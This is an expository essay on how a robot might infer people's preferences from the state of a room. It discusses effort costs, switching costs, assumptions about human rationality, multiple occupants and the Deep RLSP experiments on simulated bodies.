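A robot can also be wrong about what takes effort. If it doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it concludes from a dusty vase that someone put effort into making it dusty.

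If a robot thinks a vase is dusty only because its owner put the dust there, at one unit of effort, it expects an indifferent owner to do this with probability 0.27 and an owner who values dust at 3 to do it with probability 0.88. One dusty vase then favours a wish for dust over indifference by 3.3 to 1. A second robot knows that dust settles every week and that wiping it off takes one unit of effort, so it infers only that the owner skipped a wipe. For this robot, the vase favours a wish for dust by 1.3 to 1, which a sensible prior can easily outweigh, since few people want dust. The first robot treats dust as taking effort when leaving it there saves effort, and its error multiplies with every dusty object in the house.

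### Loyal customers and stuck ones

Economists have worked on the same ambiguity for much longer. A shopper who buys the same brand every week may prefer it, or may buy it out of habit and find switching a nuisance. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) describes a large literature that uses supermarket scanner data to separate these two causes of brand loyalty. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) notes that economists' models of such repeated choices are closely connected to maximum-entropy IRL, from which RLSP takes its model of Alice.

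Even a long record of purchases may not separate the two. According to *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022), the data can't separate the cost of switching from brand 1 to brand 2, or of switching back, from the difference in taste between the brands. They do identify the two costs added together. The repeated-choice model shows why. If a shopper prefers brand 1 by v, the preference makes her less likely to leave it and equally more likely to return:

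log-odds of leaving brand 1 = −(v + cost of leaving)

log-odds of returning to it = v − cost of returning

When we add the two lines, v cancels. A single state of Bob's carpet shows neither journey.

Handel (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large American firm where switching costs disappeared for a year. The firm, which had about 9,000 employees, replaced its menu of health plans and made everyone choose again, with no default. From the next year on, employees who did nothing stayed in the plan they had, although prices had changed substantially. For a family in the top income group, the price of the most comprehensive plan rose by $420 and the price of the middle one fell by $1,560. These plans covered the same services from the same doctors, so a preference for a particular doctor could not explain why anyone stayed.

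Handel compared people who joined the firm in different years. The cohorts each had slightly more than 1,000 members and were nearly identical in age, income and health spending. The new arrivals had no old plan to stay in, so their choices reflected the new prices.

| Choices after the price change | Most comprehensive plan | Middle plan |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the year before, with a default | 20% | 26% |
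| Just joined, choosing afresh | 11% | 43% |

The year before, 21 per cent of the earlier cohort had chosen the most comprehensive plan and 23 per cent the middle one, so the price change had barely affected their choices. An observer who took those choices at face value would have concluded that the earlier cohort liked the comprehensive plan almost twice as much as the newcomers did.

For some families, the comprehensive plan now cost more than the middle plan whatever medical care they needed, by at least $1,000 for families with low incomes. Most people in this position who already had the comprehensive plan kept it, which is even harder to explain by taste than the first comparison. Using a full model of choices and health risks, Handel estimated the average family's switching cost at $2,032, while employees spent about $4,500 a year in total. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection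 in Health Insurance*, a study of California's insurance exchange, also estimated inertia costs equal to 44 per cent of the average premium.

These figures cover everything that keeps people where they are, including never having looked at the alternatives. The effort c in Bob's case also has to cover everything that keeps him from changing the room, so a robot that measured c only by the time spent scrubbing would probably underestimate it.

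### What a failure to react can show

Most homes never have a year in which everyone must choose again. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (Chetty, 2009) shows what an observer can still learn when adjustment costs remain and their exact size is unknown. It applies this to the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which people would work more if their after-tax pay rose by 1 per cent. Adjustment costs and inattention can hide this elasticity, and if they could be any size, any observed response would be compatible with any elasticity.

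Chetty therefore assumes only that people won't put up with losses beyond some limit, such as 1 per cent of their earnings, which is enough to put bounds on their elasticity. If people don't react at all to a change in pay, their elasticity must be low enough that ignoring the change cost them less than the limit, but they may still care about pay. After the American tax reform of 1986, for example, studies found short-run reactions only among top earners. Ignoring the reform cost everyone else less than 2 per cent of income a year.

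With a limit of 1 per cent, fifteen estimates that had looked contradictory were all compatible with a single elasticity between 0.28 and 0.54. A limit of 0.5 per cent was enough to reconcile them, at an elasticity of 0.33. Chetty warns that the bounds hold only if the underlying model is right apart from such frictions. Someone must also choose the limit, just as someone must supply c to the robot.

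Under Chetty's bounds, a few large price changes are more informative than many small ones, because the range of possible elasticities narrows with the square of the change. I think a version of this applies to stains. If cleaning the carpet takes effort worth five units to Bob, and guests make a clean carpet worth five more units to him for an evening, the two cancel out. A stain he leaves for the party is then as informative as one he could have removed without effort, whereas seeing it on ten ordinary evenings would barely help us tell whether he likes it or is indifferent to it.

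### How children divide behaviour into costs and rewards

People make this kind of inference about each other from an early age. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that we assume others act to maximise the rewards they expect minus the costs they expect, and that we infer those rewards and costs from what they do. In one of their experiments, five-year-olds watched a puppet take crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The children concluded that the puppet preferred crackers, discounting its choice of cookies because convenience could explain it.

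The children could also infer costs from known rewards. One puppet preferred crackers to cookies, and another liked them equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, though neither puppet had tried to climb.

Inaction is harder to interpret. In *Not so innocent*, Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2013) describe a neighbour, Sally, who watches a child struggle to reach a package on a high shelf and does nothing. If Sally is very short, we can't tell whether she was unwilling to help or found it too hard. We think worse of her if she is a basketball player, because she could easily have helped.

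The researchers tested the idea with two puppets, one that got a toy to play music on the first attempt and one that needed six to eight attempts. Of 16 toddlers who chose a playmate, 15 picked the competent puppet. When both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, 12 of 16 two-year-olds still picked the competent one, but three-year-olds split evenly. The even split is weak evidence because children who had forgotten what they saw would also split evenly, and the control group meant to rule this out had only eight children. The later journal version, *Not So Innocent*, has a clearer result, in which children still preferred the competent puppet but judged the less competent one to be nicer.

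Effort that someone does spend is easier to interpret. According to *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, ten-month-olds infer how much someone values a goal from the effort she is willing to make to reach it, such as climbing a steep hill. If she climbs the hill, we can infer that the goal is worth at least that effort to her, but if she declines, we can infer only that it is worth no more than that.

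Several combinations of cost and reward can still explain the same behaviour, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept. They suggest that people choose among them by assuming by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding. RLSP lacks this default, because its normal prior makes liking a chore as likely as disliking it.

### Is the present amount of mess the best amount?

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a check for people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad. They should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present value is better than those on either side. Most values are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence, but it also applies to mess. A robot that resists both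 tidying Bob's room and making it messier is treating the present mess as ideal.

If Bob's thermostat is set to 20 degrees, he has probably tried other settings, and he could easily change it. The robot therefore has good reason to think that he would like both warmer and colder temperatures less. The same inference is weaker for a messy room, because tidying it takes more effort.

Bostrom and Ord discuss another possible defence of the status quo, that changing it would take too much money or effort. Few people doubt that metric units are better, yet the United States might still be right not to adopt them. This defence justifies keeping the present state without implying that it is best. It is a poor argument for a robot to borrow from Bob, because the robot would do the work of making the change.

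Bostrom and Ord offer a double reversal test for cases like this. Suppose that something pushes the quantity away from its present value, that we act to restore it, and that the disturbance later fades, leaving us with the change we originally opposed. If we wouldn't act to prevent that, our objection was probably to the transition or to novelty. Similarly, if a visiting relative tidied Bob's room and he wouldn't bother to put the mess back, he probably didn't value the mess itself. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test needs modifying and is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. For the robot, the reversal test shows only that a reason is missing.

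### Evidence that separates value from cost

The most direct remedy is to estimate the effort independently. A robot can work out how heavy a wardrobe is and how long a carpet takes to scrub. It also needs to know who would be doing the work, because the same job takes more effort for some people than for others. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, asked 200 people to judge the goals and relationships of two shapes in 100 simulated videos. A model that inferred the shapes' goals together with their physical strength matched the human judgements better than one that left out the physics. But strength is easier to infer from movement than from a room, and Bob's room may be messy mainly because he has no time to clean it, which his calendar could show better than the room does.

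The robot can also look for times when removing the stain would have taken less effort. Suppose that Bob passed up ten chances to remove it. Nine would have required an effort of 5, but on the tenth a carpet cleaner was already in the room and the effort would have been 0.5. The first nine favour indifference over dislike (v = −3) by about 3 to 1, and including the tenth raises this to 24 to 1.

If something that decays without attention is in good condition, that is good evidence that its owner wants it that way. Suppose dust settles every week and wiping a vase takes one unit of effort. An owner who dislikes dust (v = −3) will have wiped the vase this week with probability 0.88, and an indifferent owner with probability 0.27. Each clean vase therefore favours dislike over indifference by 3.3 to 1, and ten clean vases favour it by about 140,000 to 1 if she decided about each separately.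 If she dusts the whole shelf in one go, the ten vases provide only as much evidence as one.

Similar things that a person has treated differently are even better evidence. Suppose the robot finds five faint patches where someone has removed stains within easy reach, and one stain left on the ceiling. If Bob had one chance to remove each stain, with an effort of 0.5 for those within reach and 5 for the one on the ceiling, this pattern favours dislike over indifference by 78 to 1. The ceiling stain alone would have slightly favoured indifference. The robot has to assume that Bob minds all the stains equally, but that seems safer than assuming he particularly likes the one on the ceiling.

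Finally, Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred, and ask her for more information. It should ask Bob whether he would like the room tidier if he didn't have to do the work. His answer may still lean towards what he is used to. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

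If Bob's answer is doubtful, the robot could tidy one shelf, with his permission, and see what he does with it. Making a mess takes much less effort than clearing it up, so if Bob leaves the shelf tidy, that is better evidence of what he wants than the original mess was.

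## The broken vase: assumptions about human rationality

A room may not match its owner's wishes because of mistakes as well as effort. Suppose the robot finds Alice's vase in pieces. She may have wanted it broken, or she may have knocked it over by accident. In Shah and colleagues' test rooms, everything breakable was intact when the robot arrived, so their results don't show how RLSP handles accidents.

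In the repeated-choice model, if sparing the vase is as easy as breaking it (c = 0), the robot finds it broken with probability 1 − σ(βv)ᵏ. With one chance to break it (k = 1) and β = 1, someone who wants it broken (v = −2) breaks it 88 per cent of the time, and someone who wants to keep it (v = 2) breaks it 12 per cent of the time. A broken vase is therefore 7.4 times as likely if the person wanted it broken as if they wanted to keep it. If β = 0.1, the two people break it 55 and 45 per cent of the time, and the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.

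More chances make a broken vase less informative, although they make a whole one more informative. The table uses β = 1.

| Chances (k) | Vase broken: wanting that (v = −2) against wanting to keep it (v = 2) | Vase whole: wanting to keep it against wanting it broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 403 |
| 10 | 1.4 | about 485 million |
| 30 | 1.02 | about 10²⁶ |

After ten chances, even the person who wants to keep the vase has broken it with probability 0.72, because one slip is enough. Permanent damage in a house that people have used for years is therefore weak evidence that they wanted it.

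The asymmetry arises because a broken vase stays broken. If the vase were made of steel, and Alice decided again at each chance whether to leave it standing or lying down, the robot would see only the result of her last decision. Finding the vase on its side would then favour, by 7.4 to 1, the hypothesis that she wanted it there, regardless of how many chances she had.

These figures describe people who act against their wishes about one time in eight. If their wishes are stronger, a vase is still 15 times as likely to be broken after ten chances to break it when the person wants it broken (v = 5) as when they want it intact (v = −5). After a hundred chances, it is twice as likely.

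### Mild wishes, strong wishes and reversed ones

The robot needs another source for β because it can't infer β from the vase. When c = 0, the likelihood depends only on the product βv, so a careful person with a mild wish (β = 2, v = 1) breaks vases as often as a careless person with a strong one (β = 0.5, v = 4). *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a rational player with little at stake looks like an irrational player with a lot at stake.

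RLSP in effect fixes β at 1. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, not how it ranks policies. The scale still matters when the robot weighs that reward against its instructions.

A wrong β can cause a worse error if the robot already knows part of the reward. Bob dislikes the stain on his carpet (v = −1.5), but removing it would take five units of effort, so with β = 1 he leaves it 97 per cent of the time. Suppose a robot knows that percentage and the effort, but assumes β = 0.5. To match the percentage, v + 5 must equal 7 instead of 3.5, so the robot infers that v = 2 and that Bob likes the stain. Because the effort is known, it can't be rescaled along with v, so the whole error falls on v and reverses its sign.

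The sign is also uncertain because the pair (−β, −v) has the same product as (β, v). A person who reliably does the opposite of what she wants therefore fits the evidence exactly as well as an ordinary person with the opposite wish. At β = 0, a person breaks the vase half the time whatever she wants, so every reward fits equally well.

Knowing how much effort an action takes seems to solve this problem. The table shows how often each of three people spares a vase beside their path, and how often they spare one when that requires a detour that takes one unit of effort.

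| Person | No detour (c = 0) | Detour (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep it (β = 1, v = 2) | 88% | 73% |
| Careless, with a stronger wish (β = 0.5, v = 4) | 88% | 82% |
| Perverse, wants it broken (β = −1, v = −2) | 88% | 95% |

With enough vases, the robot could tell these people apart, but only if it assumes that detours are unpleasant. A person who enjoys detours (c = +1) spares the second vase 73 per cent of the time, the same rate as the first person in the table.

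The robot's prior belief about perversity also limits what it can learn. If β is certainly 1, an intact vase after ten chances favours v = 2 over v = −2 by 485 million to 1. If the robot allows a 1 per cent chance that β is −1, the ratio falls to 99 to 1, and further chances can't raise it. If both values of β are equally likely, the vase gives no evidence about the sign of v.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

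Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour the observer saw. Whatever a robot then does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

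Scientists often face too many explanations, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Every pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly any longer:

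- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else;
- the same planner and reward with both signs reversed.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation also produces a second explanation of almost the same length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite.

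Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any particular judgement about this contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

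One objection is that the same argument would imply that physicists can't use simplicity to find laws, which they do, because the history of the universe can also be split into laws that do nothing and a starting condition that lists every event. The reply is that the simplest program for Alice's behaviour may well contain her real wishes somewhere, but nothing in it marks which part is the reward. The problem of the reversed signs also remains, because two minus signs add very little to any program.

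The theorem assumes that the observer knows the person's complete policy, and seeing only a single state resolves none of the ambiguity that remains. Observing more houses helped with the batteries but doesn't help here, because the perverse explanation fits her behaviour in every house.

The robot needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. It can't get these from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions, for example that effort is unpleasant.

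Knowing how someone reached a decision would also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a full house. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds four tens. She calls in both cases, even though the two rewards are opposites. Her reasoning would show which one she has, but a room contains little evidence of anyone's reasoning.

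### Modelling particular mistakes

One response is to write down the mistakes people are known to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) starts from the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise may predict the smoking well and still get the person's values wrong. The same model would infer from a full ashtray that the person wants to smoke.

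Evans and colleagues' program infers tastes, false beliefs, temptation and random noise together. It models temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by a number that grows linearly with the delay, so that nearby rewards become disproportionately attractive. In one test, a simulated person visits a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation implies that she prefers donuts, but the program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

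In another test, she takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a donut shop on the way, even though another donut shop was closer to where she started. A perfect planner would be unlikely to do this, whether she preferred the café or donuts. When 120 people who had seen her choose the café before rated possible explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest. But the evidence for temptation is her route. A robot that sees only the final state would find her in a donut shop, where she would also be if she simply loved donuts.

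Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

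Some biases, however, can make a person's preferences easier to infer than if she were perfectly rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues also tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead of having a designer specify it. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random noise, and gave the network 8,000 examples of behaviour in small grid worlds. They measured how much of the available true reward a perfect planner would collect if it maximized the inferred reward.

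| What the learner assumed | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing about rationality | 3% |
| People are perfectly rational | 67% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| People are close to rational, with details learned from the data | 86% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 90% |

The first row is what we would expect from the theorem, since rewards in these worlds are negative about as often as positive and a random guess earns roughly zero. The last two rows show that a fairly weak normative assumption can be enough. But the network was a poor planner. For simulated people who made no mistakes, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score from about 87 to 98 per cent, a larger gain than came from learning the biases instead of making the Boltzmann assumption.

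In an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Shah mostly accepted the case for Boltzmann models. These models handle systematic mistakes poorly. If someone makes the same mistake every time, the model has to treat it as chance, like a coin that always lands on tails, or else infer that she wanted the result. Shah also warned that a learner can explain away any inconsistency by adding variables. If someone wears a seat belt and eats a lot of cake, the learner might infer that she minds dying in a crash but not dying from the health effects of cake.

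A robot could use known rewards to estimate β from a single room. Suppose it is sure that Alice values ten fragile things, such as her glasses and her phone, at two units each, and that she has had ten chances to break each of them. About three should still be whole if β = 1, and about eight if β = 2. Finding eight whole therefore suggests that she is careful, with β near 2. A broken vase beside them would then favour, by 6 to 1, the hypothesis that she wanted to break it, compared with 1.4 to 1 if β were 1. The estimate assumes that people want their phones intact, an assumption few designers would hesitate to make.

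If we know a person's rewards, we can also use their choices to detect false beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a server who earns one unit for winning a game and nothing for losing, so unexpected choices are evidence of what the server believes. When rewards are unknown, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the survey calls a strong assumption. It would be wrong if, for example, Alice left the vase on the edge of a shelf because she mistakenly thought it was plastic.

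### How far a wrong model misleads

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a learner can infer a badly wrong reward even when the person differs very slightly from the assumed model. But their proof constructs a person whose behaviour is unusual at exactly the actions the learner observes, which is unlikely in practice.

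The encouraging result limits the expected squared error in the reward weights to a constant times the average error in the model. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some minimum amount as the weights change. Roughly, once increasing a reward weight has made an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that the limit held in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including with demonstrations from real people.

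The repeated-choice model nearly meets this condition. The log-probability of sparing the vase always curves downwards in v, but it flattens as v grows, so the minimum exists only if v is bounded. If the sign of β is unknown, the condition fails because the likelihood of an intact vase has one peak for positive v and another for negative v. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits best, but Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true.

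Skalse and Abate themselves are much more pessimistic. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed dynamics or discount factor can produce an inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. Small errors in the observed behaviour can even reverse the inferred reward. For example, someone with v = 0.01 spares the vase 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with v = −0.01 spares it 49.75 per cent. These two people have opposite rewards under Skalse and Abate's measure, which does not depend on the strength of a reward.

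These are worst cases, and some errors matter much less than others. Suppose Alice has a cat that knocks the vase over one time in ten, whatever she does. If she has had one chance to break the vase and it is broken, the evidence favours a wish to break it over an accident by 4.3 to 1, but a robot that doesn't know about the cat will compute 7.4. If the vase is whole, the ratio is 7.4 with or without the cat, because the cat makes survival less likely by the same factor under both hypotheses. Hidden causes of damage therefore distort the evidence from broken things but not from intact ones.

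### A house with two people

So far, only one person has acted in the room. Suppose Alice shares it with Ben, who dislikes ornaments as much as she likes them (v = 2 for Alice and v = −2 for Ben, with β = 1). If each has five chances to break the vase, it survives with probability 0.00001. A broken vase then reflects Ben's wishes and gives no information about how much Alice wanted to keep it.

Things that people can rearrange are misleading in a different way. Suppose there are twenty steel ornaments, and Alice has decided whether to leave each of ten standing while Ben has decided about the other ten. Because they have strong but opposite preferences, about nine of hers and one of his will be standing. A robot that assumes a single owner sees ten out of twenty standing and infers v = 0, meaning that the owner doesn't care whether the ornaments stand.

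The pattern of standing ornaments across rooms can reveal the error. If nine of the ten ornaments in the bedroom are standing but only one of the ten in the study, that pattern is about 1,500 times more likely with two owners of opposite tastes than with one indifferent owner. But it is equally likely with one owner who likes ornaments in the bedroom and hates them in the study.

Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the environment as the work of several people who have different goals but share some background preferences, such as not breaking vases. This would help the robot separate Alice's errands from what everyone in the house wants. It wouldn't help where people's background preferences conflict, as Alice's and Ben's do, because the robot would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes.

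People also respond to each other. Alice may keep the vase in a locked cabinet only because Ben keeps knocking things over. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies such interactions and finds that even knowing exactly how two players behave towards each other can leave the exact reward undetermined. It therefore aims for a reward that approximately reproduces their strategic behaviour. A robot would need more than that if Alice or Ben moved out.

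### Wishes that change

A person's preferences can also change over time. Suppose Alice cared about the vase for ten years and stopped caring last week. The vase is still whole, so the robot will infer a preference she no longer has. The observed state reflects the whole past, so old preferences usually outweigh recent ones, and nothing in the vase shows when they changed.

Someone else may even have caused the change. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. A cupboard full of these products could equally belong to someone whose tastes have changed or to someone whose tastes are the same but whom the advertisements pushed into acting against them.

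Some preferences reverse predictably as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone considering joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. She divides rewards one step away by two and rewards two steps away by three, so the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home instead.

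A robot that finds a woman's unused gym membership card might conclude that she likes having the card and dislikes exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that even a complete record of her behaviour generally wouldn't be enough to identify the best policy for her. It also isn't obvious what "best" means, since she wants to exercise when she joins but not when the time comes. Someone has to tell the robot which of those wishes counts before it can decide whether to remind her about the gym or cancel her membership.

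## The balancing cheetah: learned features and a single state

RLSP stores numbers for every possible state. That works in a room of a few squares, but the joint angles and speeds of a moving body vary continuously, so nobody can list its states. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues published Deep RLSP, which replaces the list with neural networks and samples likely pasts instead of adding up all of them. They tested it on simulated bodies, including the cheetah, a flat, two-legged figure that researchers often use to compare learning algorithms. Given one state in which the cheetah was balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned roughly how to balance it.

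In these tests, a trained policy rather than a person moved the body, and Deep RLSP had to infer from a single state what that policy had been doing.

### Running time backwards

Deep RLSP has five parts, which Lindner and colleagues describe in a plain account of the work:

| Part | What it computes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A short list of numbers for each state | A network trained on recorded random movements |
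| Policy | Actions that earn reward under the current weights | Reinforcement learning, repeated as the weights change |
| Inverse policy | The action that probably led into a state | Movements of the current policy |
| Inverse dynamics | The state in which that action probably began | The recorded random movements |
| Forward dynamics | The next state | The simulator |

The algorithm starts from the observed state s0. The inverse policy predicts the last action, and the inverse dynamics model predicts the state before it. The algorithm alternates between these two models until it has gone back T steps, then runs the current policy forwards. The gradient is the total of the features along the backward path minus their total along the forward path.

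Suppose the front foot touches the ground in all ten steps of the backward path but in only three steps of the forward path. The weight on front-foot contact then rises in proportion to the difference, 7. If the hind foot touches the ground in none of the backward steps and four of the forward ones, the weight on hind-foot contact falls in proportion to 4.

In a world without chance events, this difference follows directly from RLSP's exact gradient. Each action there contributes f(s) + F(s′) − F(s), where F is the feature total the current policy can expect from a state onwards. When we add these contributions along a path, F appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign for every state in between, and cancels:

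contribution of one past = f(s₋T) + … + f(s₋₁) + f(s0) − F(s₋T)

The first terms are the feature totals of the backward path. The last term is the feature total that the current policy would collect from the same start, which the forward runs estimate.

### Why the features come from elsewhere

Lindner and colleagues learned the features with a variational autoencoder instead of writing them by hand. This network compresses each state into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the state from them. It trains only on recordings of the body moving at random, without labels or human input.

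The gradient that adjusts the weights could in principle also train the features, but one state is far too little data for a network with thousands of parameters. The network could learn a feature that identifies the observed state, and the algorithm would again arrive at the degenerate reward that explains everything. Lindner and colleagues therefore fixed the features before giving Deep RLSP s0, so that it learned only one weight for each feature.

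### Running, hopping and balancing

For the main experiments, Lindner and colleagues trained policies on known rewards for tasks such as keeping a pole upright on a cart, making the cheetah run and making a one-legged hopper hop. They then gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 states from each policy. Deep RLSP learned to move both the cheetah and the hopper forwards, though not as well as the policies trained on the true reward.

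They compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains one network to tell the expert's behaviour from the imitator's and rewards the imitator for fooling it. GAIL learned a very good policy only for the pole. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, with a standard error. Three runs are enough to show that a method fails outright, but too few to rank methods with similar results.

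An earlier method, which learns from people's judgements of video clips, needed 750 comparisons to make the cheetah run, according to Lindner and colleagues. Deep RLSP needed no comparisons, but its observed state came from a policy that someone had already trained on the true reward, so the saving is smaller than it looks.

The balancing test avoids this objection. The balancing policy came from DADS, an algorithm that finds distinct ways of moving without any reward. Nobody has a good formula for what counts as balancing, so Lindner and colleagues had to judge the result from videos. The cheetah balanced poorly and its head sometimes touched the ground, but it was recognisably attempting the same thing.

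### A rival that ignores the past

Lindner and colleagues also tried AverageFeatures, a much simpler method that doesn't simulate the past. It uses the features of the observed state as the reward weights, or the average of the features if there are several observed states. On running, it often matched Deep RLSP and sometimes beat it.

For example, suppose the features are forward speed and body height, and the observed cheetah has a speed of 5 and a height of 1. AverageFeatures then rewards 5 × speed + 1 × height, which the cheetah maximizes by running as fast as possible. For these tasks, the experiments detected little or no benefit from simulating the past, because the state already contained the speed and the features preserved it.

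AverageFeatures failed on the pole and on skills such as balancing. Its rule gives more reward for more of whatever the observed state contains, which describes staying upright poorly. If the lean of the pole is a feature and the pole leans by 0.01 in the observed state, AverageFeatures puts a small positive weight on leaning that way, so the reward is highest when the pole has fallen over.

AverageFeatures also failed in a check on small grid worlds. Alice's room shows one reason such a method can fail. The observed state contains zero broken vases, so AverageFeatures gives broken vases a weight of zero, and the robot walks through the vase. RLSP avoids this mistake by comparing the room with what an indifferent person would probably have left behind.

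The simulated past therefore matters most for preferences about what people have avoided, which are the ones that originally made the approach attractive. The running tasks supply most of the measured returns but hardly test the role of the simulated past.

### Why balancing takes one state and jumping takes fifty

A cheetah on its front leg might be balancing or halfway through a forward flip. A flipping cheetah passes through the pose at speed, so low joint velocities rule out the flip. One state was therefore enough for Deep RLSP to recover the balancing skill, while a jumping skill took about 50.

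Part of the difference is probably that a balancing body stays in much the same state, while a jumping one keeps passing through states that other movements share. Suppose a jumping cheetah is in the air 60 per cent of the time and a running one 40 per cent. If the robot sees only whether the feet are off the ground, one airborne state favours jumping over running by 1.5 to 1. Fifty separate states, of which 30 are airborne, favour it by 58 to 1.

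These snapshots are unusually informative because they record velocities as well as positions, which makes each one close to two successive frames of a film. In Alice's room, by contrast, nearly all the objects are at rest, so their velocities can't be used to tell whether she placed them carefully or dropped them.

### Learned features as a hidden prior

The features determine which preferences the algorithm can represent. A designer who writes them by hand can read the list, but when an autoencoder learns them, they depend on how much each aspect of the state varies in the recordings.

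If a vase is broken in five of 10,000 recorded states, the variance of the "broken" feature is about 0.0005. Leaving that feature out adds one two-thousandth as much squared error as leaving out a joint angle with a variance of 1. A network with limited capacity will probably leave the feature out, and no later evidence can then produce a preference about the vase.

The scale of a feature matters too. In the battery room, one action both started the train and used up a battery, and the prior determined how the credit was divided between them. Suppose instead that a network encodes the running train on a scale three times as wide as the number of batteries. If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient ascent moves the train's weight three times as far, and that weight then multiplies a number three times as large, so the train gets nine times the credit. This has the same effect as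 giving the train's weight nine times the prior variance, even though nobody chose that ratio.

Later work suggests that performance depends heavily on the features. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) tests a method resembling AverageFeatures, which averages the learned features of all the states in one demonstration and uses the result to select a policy from a pretrained model. Across 21 simulated tasks, it achieved on average 69 per cent of the expert's return. A similar method, using features from a model trained to distinguish skills, achieved 13 per cent. On the cheetah tasks, the scores were 61 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The two models also offer different policies to choose from, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

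The better features came from training the model to predict which states each policy would go on to visit, so they contain information about the dynamics. Training an autoencoder to rebuild single states doesn't particularly encourage it to learn this information. Simulating the past may be unnecessary for imitation if the features already encode where actions lead. However, Pirotta and colleagues had whole trajectories. They note that the order of the states didn't matter in their tests because each state included speeds.

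### When the one state becomes the goal

If the demonstration is a single state, the average is just that state's features. In this family of models, those features are also used as the instruction for the body to reach that state, so imitating a person and treating the state as a target are the same calculation.

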